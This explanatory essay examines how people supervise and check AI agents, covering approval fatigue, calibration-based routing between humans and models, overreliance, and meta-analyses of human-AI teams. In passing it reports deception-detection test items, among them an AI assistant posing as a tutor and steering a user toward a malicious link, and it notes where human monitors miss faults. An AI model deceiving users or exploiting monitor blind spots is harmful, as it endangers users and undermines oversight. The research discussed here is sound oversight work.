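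With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. This looked like good evidence that people gain more from extra time than agents do, presumably because they spend the first hours learning how the problem works and then apply what they learned.

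METR added up the hours from separate attempts and took the best result, so the human score at 32 hours is roughly the best of four experts' eight-hour attempts. The comparison shows that the best of several experts could beat the best of many agent runs. Because no expert worked for 32 hours, it doesn't show that one person would have kept improving for four days.

The agents in that test used models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. METR later used the seven problems in its time-horizon measurements. No newer published test seems to give people and current agents equal hours on the same research problems. Researchers now ask instead how much agents speed up a whole company.

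In November 2026, METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. According to The Rundown AI, the pace was 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The measurement was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings.

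These newer numbers measure people and agents working together, which is closer to how the companies operate. But they are harder to interpret, because no human team works on the same problems without agents for comparison. If Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast, some of that could come from more computing power or staff.

### Bainbridge on the job of monitoring

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on control rooms, cited earlier for its argument that operators lose skills when a machine takes over, also makes an argument about monitoring. When designers automate a process, they usually leave a person to watch it and step in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people do this job especially badly, for two reasons.

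The first is the vigilance decrement, the decline that Mackworth measured with his clock. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

The second reason is that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check the decisions as fast as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has little basis for overruling the computer if the company installed it because its decisions were better.

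The first reason does not apply well to supervising agents. Anthropic's engineers have too many requests to answer, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had too little to do. An agent that needs permission also stops and waits, unlike a chemical plant, which keeps running while its operator daydreams. OpenAI's agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, so people may be able to delegate some of the dullest monitoring, provided the agents catch the faults.

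But something like the vigilance problem could return in the approvals. Suppose an engineer approves 200 agent requests in a day and one of them would delete the wrong data. After 150 harmless requests, she will expect the next to be harmless too and could miss the harmful one, just as radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Pausing for her approval only helps if she reads each request.

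Bainbridge's point about speed applies almost exactly here. No engineer can follow 8.5 million tokens decision by decision, so people check whether the tests pass and whether the result seems reasonable, which takes experience. A security engineer told Anthropic about a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with judgement and experience would have recognised the danger.

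It is unclear where the next engineers with that experience will come from. Bainbridge observed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. The company now looks for people with judgement who can work on their own, but most engineers developed that judgement by doing the well-defined tasks that agents have taken over.

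### Whether overseeing agents is tiring

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of “brain fry”, its term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond a person's capacity. In a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies, people described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

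Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Respondents were asked whether they had ever experienced it, so 14% is rather low. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and about 9% among managers. The low rate among managers could mean that practice at delegating helps, or that managers oversee fewer agents.

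According to Particle News, people whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work involved little. People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 11% more minor errors than others, and 34% of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of others.

All of these data are self-reported and were collected at one time. People with too much work may use more AI tools to cope, and would have been tired anyway. People who feel exhausted may also remember more of their mistakes. The definition also includes the cause, so anyone who says yes is already attributing their tiredness to AI.

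The survey found that reported productivity rose with the number of tools up to three and fell beyond that. This doesn't imply a limit of three agents, because one tool can run several. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, but four copies of Codex are still one tool. Switching between four similar windows may be easier than switching between four unrelated programs, or it may be harder if the agents all ask for help at once.

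It is reasonable to believe that overseeing many agents tires people, but how much worse this makes their checking is unknown. Anthropic's figures show heavy demands on attention but don't measure tiredness, and the most relevant older studies are of people supervising automated cars and surveillance systems. Testing whether people who oversee agents miss more planted faults in the sixth hour than in the first would settle the matter, but no published study seems to have done this.

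The work can also be tiring because engineers have to understand code they didn't write. In Anthropic's 2025 study, most people saved time with Claude, but some spent considerably longer on tasks when they used it, because they had to clean up and understand its code. An engineer who receives 200 lines from an agent has to work out why each one is there, then do the same for another agent's code on a different problem.

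### Ways to spare attention

One could reply that today's tools are badly designed and that better ones would require less of people. Agents could summarise their work, save up minor questions and check each other before involving a person. Anthropic's staff are already building such tools, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency.

Summaries a fiftieth of the original length would cut 424 hours of reading to about eight and a half. But an agent that misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. A summary is safer when it points to something the engineer can check quickly, such as a test that failed before the change and passes now.

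In the six months before Anthropic's 2025 study, the number of actions its coding agent took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20. But with six times as many agent hours as employee hours, each person can still face more requests for input than before.

Some interruptions are also useful. The Decoder reports an Anthropic estimate that Claude's success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours in one kind of use, but only at about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where people can correct it as they go. People may bring different tasks to Claude.ai, so we can't attribute the whole gap to their corrections. Still, this estimate and OpenAI's finding that most successful long tasks needed an intervention suggest that an agent that never asked questions would often finish the wrong job. Hochstein argues that agents can't judge when a question is worth asking because they don't know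 what a person is busy with.

A good time for a model to interrupt a person is late in a task, when the person has a clear decision to make. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair before asking an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had only that question to answer and had the test results available.

Automated review also reduces how much people have to read. Aletheia, for example, rejected most of its own proofs before anyone saw them. But people are still needed. In October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. As in abstract screening, a different model or an ordinary program such as a test suite is likely to be a better reviewer than a second copy of the model that did the work.

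The clearest evidence that agents save people's attention concerns colleagues rather than supervisors. OpenAI's September report says researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help as agents got better at troubleshooting. Attendance fell at the sessions several teams held to help people with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is a before-and-after comparison, but that team's specialists did get the time back and spent it improving other systems.

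daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents* reports that people in the brain fry survey who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had 15% less burnout, an encouraging result for supervisors. That fits the idea that AI relieves people when it removes a chore and tires them when it gives them something to monitor. But burnout lasts longer than an afternoon's fatigue, and people with better jobs may be freer to hand over their chores.

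Nobody seems to have tested whether summaries, fewer interruptions or automated review make supervisors less tired or more accurate. Either company could test this with the logs it already keeps. It could give half its engineers a tool that holds minor requests for an hour and passes on urgent ones at once, plant a few known faults in the agents' work, and compare how many faults each group catches by late afternoon.

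## Sending each question to the person or the model

An engineer who supervises several agents decides case by case which of their requests deserve her attention. Routing instead uses a rule to send each question to the person or the model. The aim is complementarity, where the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether routing achieves this on a wide range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026).

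### Nine tests, with 20 answers to each question

The experiment, reported in May 2026, used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Some were about facts anyone could look up, while others involved long stories, logic puzzles or graduate-level science. In three of the tests, the task was to judge from records of an AI assistant at work whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer as final and averaged its confidence over the runs that gave that answer. They also recruited 424 people online and paid them £15 an hour. At least three people with internet access answered each question, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

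The researchers dropped one set of 300 factual questions because the model got 98% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune the routing and kept 952 for the test. The model got 68.9% of those right, and the people got 49.9%.

### Calibration and the routing rules

GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 18 percentage points. Xu and colleagues corrected the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level. If the model was right on 70% of the questions where its stated confidence was 90%, the method replaces 90% with 70%. The correction cut the average gap to about eight points.

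Routing questions by a model's confidence requires good calibration, but the confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that answers 69% of questions correctly and gives 69% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which questions to hand over. AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

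The researchers corrected people's confidence in the same way and tried four rules:

| Rule | The person's answer counts when |
| --- | --- |
| One threshold | the model's confidence is below a set level |
| Two thresholds | the model's confidence is below one level and the person's is above another |
| Threshold and comparison | the model's confidence is below a set level and no higher than the person's |
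| Comparison | the model's confidence is no higher than the person's |

Only the one-threshold rule saves people any work. The others depend on the person's confidence, so a person has to answer each question before the rule can select between that answer and the model's.

### Why routing gained four questions

The best rules got 69.3% of the test questions right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. That is 660 questions instead of 656, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

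Routing could have added little, because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect router would have reached about 77.8%. The overall scores imply that the model was right where people were wrong on about 28% of questions, so handing a random question to a person was about three times as likely to lose a right answer as to gain one. A router that sent people half of the questions only they got right would gain nothing if it also sent them 16% of those only the model got right.

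The model's confidence wasn't a good way to find questions that a person would get right and the model would get wrong either. On the deception tests, the AUROC for confidence was about 0.5, so the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On other tests, low confidence did suggest that the model was wrong, but people often found the same questions hard. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right, and the majority answer from people was right on 35.2%. People in Arthur's experiment with short stories also did no better than chance on the items DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. A router therefore has to predict whether a person is likely to be right, as well as whether the model is likely to be wrong.

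The mistakes did follow some patterns. In one deception test, people noticed social tricks, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links and code. In the fact-finding test, the 12 questions that only people got right each needed one simple search. These patterns suggested routing questions by type instead of by confidence, which a later study tried.

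### Two answers to choose from, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people better at the questions the model was unsure about. In one version, each person saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

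Most of the individual improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by five points, which could be chance. They still adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time in those cases, and when they did, they were right only 22% of the time.

In the other version, the model split each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to a person and then combined all the answers. The majority did better on fact-finding (11 of 20 questions instead of nine) and on long stories (10 of 16 instead of six). But on the stories, the model answered more than 99% of the subtasks itself. On graduate-level science, the score fell from six of 12 to one.

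The paper's introduction gives the change on the deception tests as zero percentage points, but in the detailed results, people got nine of the 17 questions right unassisted and none with subtasks. In one conversation about gardening, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

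All these results come from one small model and paid members of the public, who had about ten minutes per question. Specialists might have corrected more of the science answers. Most of the questions came from public tests, so the model may have seen some during training. That would raise its score and leave people less to correct. We can learn little from this experiment about someone who has worked on the same problem for a week.

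### What hundreds of earlier experiments found

The small gain was unsurprising given earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that teams of people and AI usually do worse than the better member alone. MIT Sloan (2024) described it as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

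The study expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the model, whichever did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Teams fell short of their better member by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, but beat the better member by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two task types was statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the AI can take over the routine parts of a creation task, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

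It also mattered who was better alone. One experiment they describe used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The likely explanation is that people who could identify the birds could tell when the AI had misidentified one, while people who couldn't spot a fake review had no basis for overruling it.

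Most of those systems were not generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an automated update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and screened papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches that of their earlier manual analysis.

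The 2024 advantage for creation tasks is not among the update's main findings. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so Xu's results may not apply to professionals.

### A closer match between people and models

The people in Xu's study scored 19 percentage points below the model, so routing had little chance of improving on the model alone. Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which people and AI performed almost equally well. It collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions and compared them with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares the Sonnet results with Xu's. Some of the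 figures are calculated from the published totals.

| Share of questions | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the model right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues show how these shares limit what routing can achieve. Compared with always using the model, the gain from a router is:

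gain = share sent to people that only people get right − share sent to people that only the model gets right

A perfect router's gain over the better of the person and the model is the smaller of the "only people" and "only the model" shares. Here that is 12.7 points, which would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tests on which a model scored below 70%.

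Real routers achieved almost none of the possible gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure, correction method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Across all the test questions, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%.

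One reason was that the models sometimes repeated the same wrong answer. In a test about household robots, people correctly refused many dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that measured confidence by agreement between its answers did not send those questions to a person. The rule therefore missed 39 corrections that people would have made.

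Routing by the kind of question didn't work either. The researchers wrote down the patterns from Xu's study and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, use them to decide whether the people or the model should answer each question. On average, the result was no better than using the model or the people alone. The patterns seem to have been specific to the earlier questions.

The human answers were still valuable because Sonnet and Gemini made many of the same mistakes. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached only 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. On seven of the eight tests, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall. A human second reader also helped more than a second model in screening abstracts.

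### Fact-checking, where routing worked

Routing did work in an earlier experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model and members of the public judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority judgment was right on 80.6%.

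People took over the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or less. They got 71.3% of these right, compared with the model's 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Here the model's confidence identified questions on which people did better than the model. The sentences were all of one kind, and people could check them with a search engine, so a sentence that confused the model wasn't necessarily hard for a person. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly exaggerates the gain, but a range of other cut-offs also worked. Rishub Jain helped lead this experiment as well as Xu's and Shi's, so no independent team has yet confirmed the success or the failures.

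### What reduces overreliance

Overreliance makes routing harder because it removes the differences between people and models that routing depends on. Checking an answer takes effort, and someone who follows a model that is usually right will save time and make few mistakes, so overreliance isn't necessarily laziness. It does mean that the person misses the mistakes they were there to catch.

Shi and colleagues' results show how easily an average can hide this. Their participants got 62.5% of questions right without help and 61.7% when they could see three possible answers from Sonnet. But on the questions Sonnet had got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a version of the subtask method that used Gemini, although overall accuracy rose slightly. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so differences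 between the groups could explain some of the change.

People who chose from the list saw the three answers in random order, without the model's confidence. This was meant to prevent overreliance, but it didn't help much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on a deception test and 16% on a test of which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its explanation may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may have looked more plausible.

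Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the sentences their model was unsure about. Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict together raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no clear difference either way.

Search results and quotations from web pages helped people most when shown without the model's reasoning or verdict. When the model was right, people who saw only this evidence got 79.3% of sentences right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence at least didn't make them less accurate. A quotation can still be useful when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

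Combining the model with people who saw this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, though part of the improvement probably came from practice, since some of the people had practised since the first round. In a later round, combining the model with practised people who had no help gave an accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made people more accurate, and seeing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may need to be withdrawn as they gain practice.

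Explanations and confidence scores are the most common remedies for overreliance, but in the 2024 meta-analysis neither reliably changed how well teams did. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could just mean that good explanations make people more likely to follow a model that is usually better than they are.

People can also commit to an answer before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance, and AI Consult's warnings usually came after the clinician had written down a decision. But the person has to do the whole task first, so the model saves no time.

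### Pooling diagnoses instead of choosing between them

A group can also benefit when its members make different mistakes, even if no one knows in advance who is right. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, because two or more judges are wrong together less often than a single judge is wrong. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

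The best evidence for this among experts comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of only professionals or only models, because the professionals and the models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Adding one model to a group of people helped, as did adding one person to a group of models.

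Pooling takes more work than routing because several people and models must answer every question. With only one person and one model, a disagreement doesn't show which is right. A hospital might reasonably pay for several opinions on a difficult diagnosis, but a council wouldn't do so for every letter from a resident. The study also used written case descriptions, so it doesn't show how well pooling works when someone still has to examine the patient.

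### When a difference is usable

Differences between a person and a model are useful for routing only when the two get different questions wrong and someone can tell beforehand which of them is likely to be right. Shi's participants and models got different questions wrong, but there was no good way to tell beforehand which would be right. In Jain's experiment, both conditions held, because the model's confidence was a good enough guide to which was likely to be right.

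A small trial can show whether a particular job meets them. Suppose the council officer and the model each label 100 of the residents' letters by subject, and a colleague who knows the town decides the correct labels. Both are right on 80 letters, only the model on eight, only the officer on seven, and neither on five. The model alone gets 88 right, and perfect routing would get 95.

The officer then looks at the 20 letters on which the model was least confident. If these include five of the seven that only she got right and two of the eight that only the model got right, sending all 20 to her would get three more letters right than leaving them to the model. Across all 600 letters, she would read 120 and about 18 more would be right. If the 20 include three of each kind, she would read just as many letters with no improvement. Because these numbers are so small, she should repeat the trial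 on another 100 letters before relying on the result, and again if the council changes the model.

She may also know why the model will fail on certain letters. Residents might call a junction "the Bend", a name that appears on no map, and a model could easily mistake a letter about it for a complaint about a bend in another road. The software could send her every letter that contains the name, however confident the model is. She should still test this rule, because Shi's attempt to reuse Xu's patterns shows that a plausible rule can fail on new material. But the rule has the advantage of using information the model lacks, and she knows which letters that information affects.
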